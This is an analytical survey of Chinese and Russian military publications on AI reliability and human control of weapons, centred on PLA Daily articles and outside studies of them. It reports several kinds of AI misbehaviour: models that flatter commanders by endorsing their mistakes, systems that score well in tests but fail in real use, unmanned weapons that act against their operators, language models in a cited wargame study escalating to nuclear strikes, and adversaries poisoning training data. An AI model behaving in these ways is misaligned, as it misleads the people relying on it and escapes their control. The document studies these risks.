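# Chinese and Russian military writings on AI reliability and human control

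## Which publications these are and what they can show

Military artificial intelligence (AI) includes software that recognises objects in camera and radar images, steers drones, sorts intelligence reports and proposes plans to commanders. China and Russia both count it among their strategic technologies. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Communist Party, whose leader, Xi Jinping, told them in 2017 to speed up "intelligentization". The PLA uses "intelligentized warfare" to mean the stage of war in which AI is central, following mechanized war and the "informatized" war of networks and precision weapons. Russia adopted a national AI strategy in 2019, and its Defence Ministry adopted a concept for military AI in 2022.

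Officers, military academics and defence engineers in both countries write publicly about these plans. Much of the writing is enthusiastic, but a good part of it deals with how AI fails, how a military should test it and which decisions a person has to make. Foreign analysts rely on this literature because neither military publishes most of the orders that govern its weapons. They can read a Chinese officer's article on the danger of machine error, for example, but not the order on when a Chinese drone unit may fire. What the article reveals about the order depends on who published the article, who cleared it and what the officer could have known.

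### The Chinese publishers

The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, commands the PLA and issues its binding regulations. The Academy of Military Science, which reports to the Commission, researches strategy and operations, and the National Defence University trains officers from senior colonel upwards. Both write textbooks for the officer corps. The National University of Defence Technology, the PLA's main school of science and engineering, has its own press.

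The Academy also publishes two journals, *China Military Science* and *Military Art*. Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, considers them arguably the most authoritative Chinese military periodicals. Specialists also write for other specialists in a wide range of technical journals, many of them run by the PLA's universities or the defence industry. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, studied 59 articles on obstacles to military AI. Twenty were by people affiliated with the PLA, 16 by engineers or researchers in the defence industry, and 12 by academics at civilian universities.

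*PLA Daily*, founded in 1956, is the army's official newspaper. Its readers are mainly serving soldiers and members of the paramilitary People's Armed Police, and its editors check that articles fit Party and military positions. Its opinion page can still publish people who know the subject. In January 2025 it printed *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), which discusses artificial general intelligence, meaning AI on a par with human intelligence. Rong and Hu both work at the National Defence University, and Hu, who held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

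New Regulations on Military Theory Work took effect in March 2026, but Beijing has not released the full text. Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, pieced together the main provisions from the official announcement and a series of *PLA Daily* articles. Each unit's Party committee has overall responsibility for theory work, management departments inspect the projects, and panels of experts, peers and likely users judge the finished work. According to *PLA Daily*, the regulations were introduced partly because researchers had been setting their own agendas, seeking quick results and exaggerating their findings. These problems are a reason to be cautious about any PLA article from the years before the regulations.

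### The Russian publishers

The Defence Ministry and its General Staff, which plans and directs operations, back Russia's main journal of military theory, *Military Thought* (*Voennaya Mysl*), which dates from 1918. According to the Max Planck Digital Library, the journal is directly subordinate to the General Staff, and during the Cold War its covers carried a stamp reserving it for generals, admirals and officers. That restriction ended in 1989, and the journal has been free to read online since 2020. *Defining Russian Military Science* (Bartles, 2021) describes the journal's contributors as mostly senior officers and military academics. The journal is written for senior officers, specialists in the ministry's institutes, teachers and students at military academies, and the defence industry. Even high-ranking officers publish speculative articles in it. For example, CNA's *Artificial Intelligence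 and Autonomy in Russia* (2022) includes a translated article on the wars of the future by a lieutenant general, a major general and a reserve colonel.

The Russian Academy of Military Sciences publishes a bulletin, *Vestnik Akademii voennykh nauk*. The academy is a learned society of officers and civilian scholars with regional branches, not the counterpart of the Chinese academy of the same name. *Visions of Future Warfare in Russian Military Publications* (Wawrzeniuk and Göransson, 2021) treats the bulletin and *Military Thought* as the two most prominent public outlets for scholarly military thinking in Russia. *Armeisky Sbornik* ("Army Collection"), a Defence Ministry monthly, is more practical, with articles by officers on training, tactics and equipment.

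Part of the clearance is paperwork. *Правила направления, рецензирования и опубликования статей*, the submission rules of a journal at an institute of the Russian National Guard (Rosgvardia), require serving authors to attach a finding on how secret their article's contents are. The National Guard is separate from the Defence Ministry, so the rules illustrate the kind of check a Russian officer faces, but not the exact procedure at *Military Thought*.

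### From binding orders to newspaper columns

Doctrine here means binding official guidance on how forces fight. Finkelstein (2021) points out in *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine* that the PLA has no single term for this; Chinese officers speak of operations regulations, operational methods and operations laws. Russia's published Military Doctrine sets out how the state views threats and when it may use force, but it doesn't tell a company commander how to fight.

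| Authority, highest first | China | Russia | Open to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding regulations | Guidelines on Joint Operations (Trial), 2020 | Combat regulations | Mostly not |
| Official concepts and white papers | Defence white paper, 2019 | Military AI concept, 2022 | In part |
| Textbooks and reference works | *Science of Military Strategy* | *Military Encyclopedia*, 1994–2004 | Yes, but many are old |
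| Journal articles | *China Military Science*, technical journals | *Military Thought*, *Armeisky Sbornik*, the Academy's bulletin | Yes, with gaps in China |
| Newspaper commentary | *PLA Daily* | *Krasnaya Zvezda*, the Defence Ministry's paper | Yes |

The Chinese guidelines of 2020 are at the top of this ranking, but their text was never published. The Central Military Commission announced them that November, and a Defence Ministry spokesman, quoted in PLA Daily's *China's guidelines on joint operations aim for future warfare* (2020), called them the top-level code of conduct in the PLA's combat doctrine. About three dozen articles followed, most of them in near-identical official wording. Finkelstein judged the text "undoubtedly a controlled if not classified document" and expected no release, whereas the US armed forces publish many of their equivalents.

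The PLA has published even less on AI. Bresnick found in 2024 that it had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and that the definitions in circulation were deliberately vague. At the end of 2025, *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola 2025) still found no published Chinese strategy document on military AI, in contrast to Russia's 2022 concept. The 2019 white paper, still the latest as of July 2026, mentions the subject only briefly.

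Textbooks fill some of the gap. Joel Wuthnow, a specialist at the US National Defense University, calls the *Science of Military Strategy* "doctrinal teaching materials" in the Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*. The textbook is not doctrine, but its writers probably had access to classified documents, including China's formal military strategy. Much of it is also so abstract that it could apply to any army. The most authoritative texts usually contain the least about AI. For details of a sensor, an algorithm or a failed trial, readers have to turn to journals, where an article may represent only its author's views.

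### Human control, reliability and testing

Writers on military AI distinguish three kinds of human control, with a human in, on or out of the loop. They differ, for example, in what happens when jamming cuts an attack drone's radio link ten seconds before it strikes a vehicle that its image-recognition software has marked as an enemy troop carrier.

With a human *in* the loop, the drone needs a person's approval for each strike. If the link fails before approval arrives, the drone has to break off and circle or fly home. With a human *on* the loop, the drone attacks by itself while an operator watches and can call it off. If the link fails, the operator can no longer do so, and whether the attack stops or continues to the end depends on a setting that an engineer chose months earlier. With a human *out of* the loop, losing the link makes no difference, because nobody was going to intervene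 after launch.

Even under the strictest arrangement, an operator can lose the ability to cancel a strike. The operator may approve it twenty seconds before jamming begins, and then be unable to call it off when a bus pulls up beside the target. An author who asks for human control therefore says little until he explains what the machine should do when it loses contact with the operator. Rong and Hu, for instance, present a choice between a human in the loop with full oversight and a human out of the loop with complete autonomy, which omits the case where a human approves a strike and then loses contact.

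A system is reliable if it does its job correctly, at a known rate, under stated conditions. A recognition program might find 95 out of 100 vehicles in clear summer weather but only 60 in snow, so the summer figure would be of little use to a commander in January. Test and evaluation means measuring this performance and judging whether it is good enough. Engineers set a task, conditions and a passing score, then run trials, and someone with authority decides whether units may have the system. This is harder for software trained on data. Engineers can read the rules of an older command program line by line, but trained software has no such list of rules, so testers sample its behaviour, and the sample covers only the weather, terrain and enemy tricks they thought to include.

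Reliability and human control are separate matters. A reliable drone may fire without human approval, and an operator who must approve an unreliable drone's targets may approve all of them.

### Belief, permission and practice

A military article on AI may be evidence of what its author believes, what the institution behind the journal allows into print, or what units do. Readers abroad tend not to distinguish these when they use a phrase such as "the Russian view", which Bartles objects to. An officer who publishes in *Military Thought* is giving an opinion, much as a Western officer would in a Western journal, and the articles together show a range of Russian views rather than an official position.

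The Chinese example specialists cite most is *Unrestricted Warfare*, a 1999 book that became famous abroad as a supposed key to Chinese strategy. War on the Rocks' *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* describes it as the work of two colonels "thinking as individuals" and instead recommends the *Science of Military Strategy*, which 35 researchers at the Academy of Military Science produced.

It is easier to see what an institution permits from many articles than from one. When three dozen pieces on the joint guidelines repeat the same sentences, someone has issued an official line. Writing on AI was less uniform, at least in its early years. In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) read 52 articles from 2017 to 2020, found disagreement about the basic features of intelligent warfare, and inferred that the PLA had not yet reached an official understanding. The inference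 is sound within limits, but it is several years old, and a classified position could exist alongside public disagreement. RAND's *Deciphering PLA Media Commentaries on North Korea* supports reading many articles together, since it found that single commentaries often carried little authority, while long-term trends in them could reflect shifts in official thinking.

Russian authors may be less free to express their own views than the variety of their articles suggests. CEPA, a Washington research institute, hypothesises that the Defence Ministry, the General Staff's research centres and the other bodies that contribute to Russian strategy express views already set by the president and his close allies. If this is right, an article that doubts whether one system is ready should be easier to publish than one that doubts military AI in general, since Vladimir Putin has repeatedly demanded more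 of it.

The journals are weakest as evidence of military practice. Wawrzeniuk and Göransson see no necessary link between published visions of war and military decisions, which also depend on political rivalries, old equipment and the interests of the arms industry. Puranen and Kukkola note that Russian theorists wrote more and more about information, psychology and other non-military means through the 2010s, while the armed forces kept making plans and building weapons for limited high-tech wars and nuclear deterrence. Theory can also lag behind events. Western commentators credited Russia with a theory of "hybrid war" from 2014 on, but the earliest discussion Bartles could trace in *Military Thought* dates from late 2015.

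Purchasing records come closer to practice. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. A request shows that an office had decided it wanted a product, but not whether the product arrived, worked or reached a unit.

### What does not reach print

In February 2025 China's internet regulator issued rules on military information online. The rules cover other undisclosed material as well as military secrets, and according to press reports that Morris cites, the banned topics include weapons development, weapons testing and drills. A Chinese author may therefore discuss testing as a problem but should not be expected to post test results, and readers cannot infer how often systems fail from a lack of reported failures.

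Self-censorship is harder to measure. Openly criticising the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick reads recommendations as veiled criticism. When an author urges China to build better sensors or set stricter test standards, Bresnick infers that the author finds the current ones inadequate. This is reasonable but can be wrong, because engineers everywhere end their papers by asking for more work in their own field.

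Writers can also use foreign examples to raise an awkward point. Some of the Chinese articles in Bresnick's collection discuss how other militaries, mostly the American, have approached building AI systems, and a weakness found there may be one the author also sees at home. The three Russian officers whom CNA translated describe an unnamed state, "a recognized leader in high technologies", which builds a complex command system and thereby gives its enemy more vulnerable points to strike. They plainly have an adversary in mind, but we cannot tell from the text whether they also meant this as a hint to their own ministry. A reader who looks for hidden criticism in every American example will see it even where there is none.

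Bresnick notes that civilian academics probably have little access to sensitive programmes, and that even PLA authors may not know about the latest work or may not be allowed to discuss it. He does not claim that the people he cites have influence.

The record has gaps, with larger ones for China than for Russia. *China Military Science* appears to be no longer open to the public, and the Chinese navy and air force newspapers went offline several years ago. Bresnick used a snapshot of China's main academic database, which may miss newer or more specialised journals, and he warns that censors could remove whole publications from it. The main Russian journal is open, but Wawrzeniuk and Göransson had to leave out the Academy of Military Sciences' closed-door conferences.

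Morris uses wargames to show what happens when there are too few texts to rely on. He has watched colleagues playing China strike Japanese or Philippine civilians early on, or launch nuclear weapons first, which contradicts both the textbooks and, in his view, China's past conduct. He attributes this to players imagining what America would do in China's place. But he also calls these textbooks badly outdated, and describes such texts as "guideposts, not predictors".

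## What PLA Daily says about AI errors and the commander's authority

Since at least 2018, writers in *PLA Daily* have consistently argued that software may sort information and propose options, but a human commander must make the final decision and answer for it. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026), who teaches international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, counted how often they repeat this claim and compared it with the purge of the PLA's most senior officers and the leadership's worry about false reports from units.

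### How often the claim appears

Lim started with more than 145,000 articles that PLA Daily published between January 2018 and June 2026. Lim searched the full texts for Chinese terms about AI, command and Party control, which left about 57,000 articles, and then used combinations of keywords and nearby phrases to find particular themes. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human the final decision, or the responsibility for it, in wording such as "the commander decides" or "humans bear final responsibility".

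Nobody sorted the articles by hand, and Lim presents the results as a measure of how often certain wording occurs. The method can't distinguish an author who spends a whole page arguing for human command from one who adds a sentence about it at the end. It might also count an article that only describes an American rule.

| *PLA Daily* articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
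| Assert the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Share of AI articles | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |
| Link AI to training data or data quality | 9 | 77 | 8.6 times |
| Share of AI articles | 0.9% | 3.1% | 3.3 times |

The counts are Lim's, and the shares are calculated from them. If authors had affirmed the commander's authority at the 2018 rate, about 117 articles would have done so in 2025. The newspaper's growing coverage of AI therefore accounts for about 72 of the 108 extra articles, and only 36 come from authors making the point more often. Articles that link AI to command roughly tripled, which alone would raise the count from 45 to about 135. The remaining 18 or so articles are few enough that they could reflect ordinary variation from year to year.

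Lim's 3.4-fold increase is therefore correct, but most of it occurred because the newspaper now writes much more about AI. The evidence better supports Lim's more modest conclusion that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the claim about human command. Concern about data has grown far faster than AI coverage, and the newspaper published another 71 articles on it in the first six months of 2026.

Lim takes the repetition as evidence of what the institution has committed itself to in public, not of what officers believe.

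### Responsibility and ability

A *PLA Daily* article published on 31 December 2024 gives one of the more detailed defences of human command. According to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post report, the article argues for a model in which "humans plan and AI executes". Commanders devise the strategy and tactics, and AI carries them out under some human oversight. The article also supports having machines analyse data and suggest actions while the commander makes the final choice.

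A commander can reject a strike that a machine proposes, but a machine carrying out a plan will encounter things the planner did not foresee, such as refugees on a road that was empty that morning. Someone has to decide beforehand whether the machine should then stop and ask for instructions, and the slogan leaves that open. The author's example is missile defence, where even advanced systems typically rely on an operator for the final decision, but the operator may have only seconds to make it.

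The article argues for keeping the commander partly because AI has no self-awareness, cannot reflect on what it has done, works within limits set by its algorithms and seldom produces anything original. Better software could weaken these reasons. The article's other reason is responsibility, which does not depend on how good the software is, because a court martial cannot punish a program. Lim finds that responsibility is central to the newspaper's case. A 2025 article, for instance, argues that AI cannot settle who has authority and who is accountable, because only a human commander can bear the risks of war.

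Making a commander responsible for a strike establishes who is to blame, but it doesn't help him notice that the target is wrong. The New Year's Eve article does claim that human decisions guard against errors from AI's "black-box nature", meaning that users cannot see how the system reached its result. But that also makes the safeguard weak, because a commander who receives a recommendation without reasons can only check it against other reports or his own judgment. If he has no other reports and no time, his approval does little to prevent a mistake.

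Other contributors to *PLA Daily* have a low opinion of commanders' judgment. In May 2021, one called decisions that rest only on a commander's experience dull and slow (*PLA Daily*, 2021). The writer listed how long forces took to act on a target after observing it: about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001, ten minutes in Iraq in 2003 and almost no time in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. The figures compare very different kinds of war, but they are clearly meant to show that forces now have to decide much faster.

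More than five years later, Zhang Xicheng (2026) made the same complaint in *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先*, a 25 November commentary on competing in the "intelligentization" race. Zhang criticises units that have received new equipment but still plan by old experience and habits.

The two views are compatible, because the authority to decide is separate from the knowledge behind a decision. But together they describe a commander who must make the final decision quickly, based on what software shows him, and who should distrust the habits that might have made him doubt the software's output.

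Although the PLA is a Party army, articles in Lim's corpus that defend human command in operational terms outnumber those that invoke Party control by well over 20 to one. Lim warns against reading too much into this ratio, because professional duty and Party control overlap in the PLA, and because an officer who defends the commander's role may also be defending his profession against political interference.

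The Chinese government takes the same position. On 11 March 2026 Jiang Bin, a Defence Ministry spokesman, said that humans must stay in charge of military AI and objected to giving algorithms power over life and death. He was responding to a question about American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran, and a criticism of the United States is weak evidence of how the PLA arranges its own command posts.

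### The errors that authors name

Most of the dangers that PLA authors discuss today had appeared in print by May 2020. An article in *PLA Daily* (2020) argued that states would field AI that was neither robust nor predictable, because no great power would risk falling behind. It called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is safest for itself and both end up worse off.

The same author doubted that AI would work reliably in a fast-changing battle. Several AI systems operating close together could come into conflict and cause accidents, and an enemy would try to break into them or feed them poisoned data. Human supervision could weaken or disappear. The author imagined a fully automated war in which AI quickly picks out targets ranging from missile silos to aircraft carriers. The other side then has so little time to respond that striking first becomes tempting, and a misjudgment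 could be catastrophic.

In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Of these, 132 dealt with military AI, including 40 on its use in decisions, 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on manipulating what people think and feel, and 10 on building a picture of the battlefield. Takagi reports arguments that a keyword search would miss, but he says only that "many" or "some" articles raise a given danger, so it is hard to know how common each worry was.

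The most technical passages concern data. Many machine-learning systems learn from labelled examples, such as photographs in which someone has marked the tanks, but reconnaissance and intercepted communications supply vast amounts of unlabelled material. The enemy also hides its forces and puts out decoys, and fighting in several domains at once distorts and corrupts the data further. If an enemy parks dummy launchers in the open and keeps the real ones under nets, a model trained on the resulting images will learn to find the dummies. Several authors conclude that methods that succeeded in speech recognition or self-driving cars have limits in war, because they rely on correlations, and incomplete or false data yield misleading ones.

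Lim found similar warnings over a longer period. One author describes a model that directs fire at secondary targets because its training data were skewed. Others warn of "high score, low ability", where a system does well in an evaluation but can't handle unfamiliar cases because it learned from too narrow a set. Engineers writing in Chinese technical journals discuss in more detail how to test for this.

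The 2023 article said that ChatGPT predicts the next word from probabilities in its training data, and therefore cannot recognise its own errors, does not update in real time and gives more or less random answers on military subjects that the data do not cover. It added that an adversary could contaminate the data. Developers have since connected language models to search tools and current databases, which addresses much of the complaint about updating. These connections do not prevent contamination, however, and they give an adversary another way to attack the models.

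Writers disagree about loss of control, or at least have opposite worries. Some of those Takagi read feared that unmanned weapons would act against their operators' intentions because of design or manufacturing faults, or would kill civilians indiscriminately because software has no empathy and no grasp of the laws of war. At least one wanted to keep a human in the loop for this reason. But in April 2023 a writer in *PLA Daily* (2023) complained that unmanned platforms had too little autonomy, performed weakly and did not suit a fast battlefield against a strong opponent. The writer asked for platforms that can hold formation, evade threats and carry out orders from crewed vehicles largely on their own, but did not say whose platforms were so weak.

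Several of the 2023 authors feared that military operations would move too fast for political leaders and escalate a crisis into a war nobody had chosen. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Rong and Hu of the National Defence University accept that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could reduce miscalculation by improving intelligence, but they expect better predictions to make leaders overconfident and ready to gamble. They also argue that if AGI favours the attacker, the best defence becomes a first strike. They cite wargame research at Cornell University in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral posture.

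Rong and Hu add that AGI is opaque and unpredictable, and that people have no practical experience of using it in war. They say this creates an "artificial intelligence fog" on top of the usual fog of war. The idea appears again almost two years later in *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性*, an article of 5 November 2026 on uncertainty in command. It opens by claiming that AI has embedded uncertainty less visibly in every link of the command chain rather than removing it.

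### Software that agrees with the commander

In June 2026 the newspaper discussed an error that the older lists lack. Liu, in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports on an article about the tendency of AI models to adapt their answers to what the user seems to want, even endorsing obvious mistakes. The *PLA Daily* author attributes this tendency to how developers train the models and to user feedback. People tend to give high ratings to answers they agree with, so a model trained on those ratings becomes more likely to agree, whether or not the person is right.

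The author considers this far more dangerous in the military than in daily life. Generative AI is entering command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming, and in each it can reinforce a prejudice, leave out alternatives and justify a choice already made. Suppose a commander is convinced that the enemy will land on the northern beaches. He asks the software to assess the coming northern landing, and it lists the evidence for one. His intelligence staff and the officers preparing a wargame phrase their questions the same way. The commander then has three results that support his opinion, but all three were produced by assuming it was correct.

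Sycophancy is a harder problem for the newspaper's usual position than loss of control or poisoned data. The New Year's Eve article relies on the commander to catch the machine's mistakes, but a sycophantic system repeats the commander's own mistake back to him with supporting detail. Giving him the final decision doesn't help, and it may do harm if the software has made him more certain.

The June article called for action to prevent this. Foreign researchers had been studying the same problem for some time. *Digital yes-men* (2025), a notice from the Asser Institute, a Dutch research institute, presents a paper by Jonathan Kwik that proposes reducing the risk through better system design and better user training. Either could become a fairly precise instruction. Testers could ask a model each question twice, with opposite opinions attached, and count how often the answer changes. A headquarters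 could forbid its staff to mention the commander's preferred option when they query the software. This rule would be easy to follow, and an inspector could check compliance from the stored queries.

### Which remedies a unit could use

Few of the remedies in the military press are nearly that detailed. Rong and Hu want AI to remain under human control and "aligned" to human values, and they tell readers to embrace AGI boldly while staying cautious. They write that AGI loses much of its deterrent effect if humans keep the authority to fire, but that machines decide who lives if humans give it up. They do not choose between these options or name a weapon, decision or office to which their advice would apply. They invite readers to think about the problem, but according to the article's English translator, it had no visible successor. PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 moved on to practical matters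 such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models.

In an earlier article for the navy's newspaper, *People's Navy*, Zhang Long tells sailors to reject both contempt for AI and the belief that it can do everything. *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang 2024; the date is that of the translation by the China Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College) argues that AI can disrupt the form of war but cannot change its essence, which remains political and bloody, and that soldiers and the common people still decide the outcome.

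This "cannot" hardly restricts weapons. In the same passage, Zhang Long expects networks of weapons with a weak centre or none, which will "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model". The passage gives no guidance on when a captain should overrule a targeting program. Another article in the series is at odds with the "cannot". Christopher Sharman, the institute's director, summarises it as praising unmanned systems for the flexibility gained by eliminating the need for command and control.

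In October 2026 *PLA Daily* published two more general pieces. One, "Military rules before algorithms" (*军规先于算法*), begins by saying that a technical advantage does not turn into fighting power by itself. According to the article, muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organisation, tactics and command. Putting rules first is at least the right kind of remedy, because people can write rules down and enforce them.

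The other, *把握军事智能化发展時与势*, is an overview of trends in military AI dated 24 October. It opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that technical advances change the way armies fight almost by force, and often against the will of their commanders. The quotation is an odd choice for a newspaper that usually puts the commander in charge of the technology, though an opening quotation is weak evidence of a position.

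Zhang Xicheng's commentary of November 2026 is more practical, with proposals that a brigade could begin soon. He argues that weapons and software will not become combat capability if they stay in the laboratory or exhibition hall, so units should build human-machine teamwork, AI-assisted assessment and data support into realistic training against an opponent. He also wants better data links and officers who understand both algorithms and tactics. But he names no AI error that units should look for in the exercises and no result that would lead them to reject a system. Such training could reveal faults or simply get people used to the equipment.

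In the PLA Daily article *莫让“AI帮手”成泄密缺口*, He Jialong and Chen Xin (2026) describe an incident in an armed police unit in Guangxi, in southern China. A soldier unhappy with his fitness results was about to type the standards for a five-kilometre cross-country run into an AI app on his phone when his platoon leader stopped him. Such details, put together, could reveal how hard the unit trains. The soldier wanted to delete the app, but the platoon leader told him to keep it and ask about running technique in general.

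The unit has since issued cards listing ten things to think about before using AI and ten to check before entering text, and some of its soldiers now remind the others. Any unit could copy this procedure, but it protects secrets and does not protect soldiers from bad advice. The soldier in the story followed the app's training plan and some of his results improved, but nobody asks whether the plan was sound.

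### Why the warnings do not slow the authors down

Takagi examined whether the PLA was overlooking AI's weaknesses, as some American experts had suggested, and concluded that it was not. The dangers described in *PLA Daily* closely resemble those in American articles. Takagi found it more interesting that the newspaper's writers still expected so much from AI.

Their main reason was that AI would bring forms of war to which present limits might not apply. They conceded that current AI was only a set of numbers in a neural network and did not understand cause and effect. But they argued that enough data and a large enough model might turn a change in quantity into a change in quality, and they took ChatGPT as proof. Some foresaw three stages, in which AI would first help commanders with questions about past wars, then write operational plans under their guidance, and finally run the process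 from planning through combat. They cited AI's scores on the American bar exam and in a biology olympiad as evidence that it could reach the final stage. They also pointed to AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and beat the earlier AlphaGo.

A popular saying among these authors is that first-class armies design wars while second-class armies respond to them. One author illustrates the point with early twentieth-century London, where 300,000 horses left manure all over the streets until the motor car ended the problem. Many problems of conventional war might disappear in the same way.

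The comparison with horse manure doesn't fit the errors listed in the articles. Manure disappeared because horses did, but poisoned data and misleading correlations come with AI and increase as more of it is used. AlphaZero is not a much better guide, since Go has fixed rules, an undisputed winner and no hidden pieces. Other contributors to PLA Daily pointed out at the time that war has none of these.

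Takagi writes about what "the PLA" believes, but some PLA writers may be worried and others enthusiastic. If so, perhaps no one weighed the risks and decided to accept them. Takagi found no firm answer in history about who will be right. In the 1920s the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet predicted that bombing alone would win wars, but in the Second World War it did not. In the same decade, German officers built a theory around tanks that were still primitive, and in 1940 it worked.

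Fear of falling behind explains part of the optimism better than any of these arguments do. The 2020 article treated the race for military AI as a danger in itself. By November 2026, Zhang Xicheng was comparing preparation for intelligentized war to a compulsory exam question that goes to whoever answers first, and he saw not answering as the greatest risk. On that view, an army should fix AI's faults as it proceeds rather than wait.

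### Irreplaceable commanders and the purge

On 24 January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim calls them the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Five of the six officers whom Xi Jinping had appointed to the commission in 2022 were now gone, leaving only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, whose career was in discipline inspection. When Lim wrote in August 2026, the Joint Staff Department had no chief, for the first time since the Cultural Revolution. Lim cites an estimate that permanent appointees filled barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts.

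Lim noted that a single meeting of the Party's Central Committee could fill the commission's seats. The committee has since held its Fifth Plenum, and by early November the PLA's official website was reporting on lecturers who visited units to explain it. Lim's figures date from August, so they may no longer be current.

Lim sees a contradiction in *PLA Daily* calling experienced commanders irreplaceable while the PLA is running out of them. Lim connects this with procurement research by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, who suggest that China's leaders may look to AI to make up for weak and inexperienced officers. This idea has almost no support in *PLA Daily*. Lim argues that if the leadership is replacing commanders' judgment with software, it is contradicting its own military's stated position. In that case, damage to the command structure would be a greater obstacle than any shortage of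 technology.

The contradiction is real, but Lim overstates it. Most of the wording that Lim counted requires a human to make the final decision, but not a particular human. Zhang Youxia's successor can be held responsible for a decision just as he could. Experience is a separate matter, but the articles of 2021 and November 2026 show that the newspaper also publishes writers who regard old experience as an obstacle. Joel Wuthnow, whom Lim cites, thinks the disruption is temporary. He worries more about the late 2020s, when better-qualified commanders may have too little standing to contradict Xi.

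The newspaper's rule would also allow software to largely replace the commander's judgment in practice. An inexperienced general who accepts every plan his software proposes still makes the final decision and bears the responsibility, so he meets every requirement in the articles even though the software is in effect in command. Ruling this out would require a standard for what a commander must know or check before his approval counts, and the articles discussed here contain no such standard.

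### False reports as a source of AI error

Lim's other contradiction concerns data. About 340 articles in the corpus connect AI with training data, data quality, sampling or data governance. Terms for false and concealed reporting also appear in 50 to 70 *PLA Daily* articles a year. The phrase for data fabrication appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. At the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary regulations against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", which may explain the increase.

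Well over a hundred articles mention AI and data integrity together, but Lim found none that connects the purges with the quality of the data that military AI would use. Lim searched for several combinations of terms for false reporting, pressure, poisoned data and AI, and found only discussions of fraud in civilian statistics, manipulation by an enemy and technical flaws in datasets.

The missing argument is that AI plans can be wrong because frightened officers file false reports. For example, an officer who has seen his superiors disappear might report that 90 of his brigade's 100 vehicles work when only 60 do. A planning program would combine his figure with similar ones from other brigades and propose an operation that needs more vehicles than they have. Headquarters would see a precise plan and a calculated chance of success, with no sign that officers had inflated the numbers to stay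 out of trouble. If the PLA later trains new models on its stored reports and exercise results, those models will reproduce the exaggeration.

Outside analysts had already described how people distort the information that leaders receive. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) describes subordinates who filter intelligence to suit the leadership. Lim also credits Rob Pierce, who predicted that the purges would lead to inflated readiness reports, and Christopher Nye, who argued that honest assessments had stopped moving upwards. Pierce and Nye discuss only how false reports mislead leaders, while Lim also traces how those reports enter the software.

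Not all military AI is exposed to this. Programs that track submarines or recognise vehicles learn mainly from sensor data rather than from readiness reports, which can be inflated. The danger is greatest for decision-support systems that draw on readiness assessments, supply records and personnel files, and a leader who distrusts his officers is most likely to want these systems. Lim does not identify a PLA system in service that has failed in this way, so this is a risk rather than a known event.

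It also resembles the newspaper's account of sycophancy. According to the June 2026 article, a model agrees with its users because training rewards agreement. An officer who reports what his superiors want to hear is responding to the same kind of reward, but he faces a much heavier penalty for getting it wrong. A commander could receive flattering figures from his units and then have flattering software confirm them. The newspaper treats this behavior in software as an engineering problem that is open to discussion, while the same behavior in officers leads back to Xi's campaign.

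Lim offers a weak and a strong reading of the silence. On the weak reading, PLA authors may understand the problem but cannot write in the Central Military Commission's own newspaper that its chairman's purges encourage officers to lie. On the strong reading, the institution has not recognised the connection. Lim says it is impossible to tell from open sources which is right, and bases the argument on the weak one. Even if officers see the problem, they cannot use their press to debate it, spread a correction or build better habits.

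The weak reading is more plausible. The disciplinary regulations show that the leadership knows about fabricated results, and the articles on training data show that the newspaper's writers know what bad inputs do to a model. It's hard to believe that no officer has made the simple inference that fabricated results make bad training data.

Lim's inference from the weak reading goes a little too far, however. The PLA also discusses its problems outside *PLA Daily*, and it would not choose the newspaper for this one. Officers could raise it in a classified report or a closed meeting. A keyword search could also miss an author who makes the point indirectly, by writing about a foreign army or an old campaign. Purchasing records might be better evidence than more newspaper articles. If the PLA began asking suppliers for tools that check units' readiness reports against sensor data before a planning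 program uses them, somebody there would have seen the connection, even if *PLA Daily* never mentioned it.

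## The Academy of Military Science and the strategy textbooks on machine autonomy

*PLA Daily* says that a human commander will make the final decision, as Lim found, but it seldom explains which decisions this covers. A war involves thousands of them, from whether to start it to when a single missile battery fires. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science have specified more precisely which ones they would hand to a machine, and other Chinese theorists have given dates for handing them over.

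### The Academy and its journal

The Academy, founded in 1958, is the PLA's highest-level research institute, according to Wikipedia's *PLA Academy of Military Science*. Its researchers write articles for *PLA Daily*.

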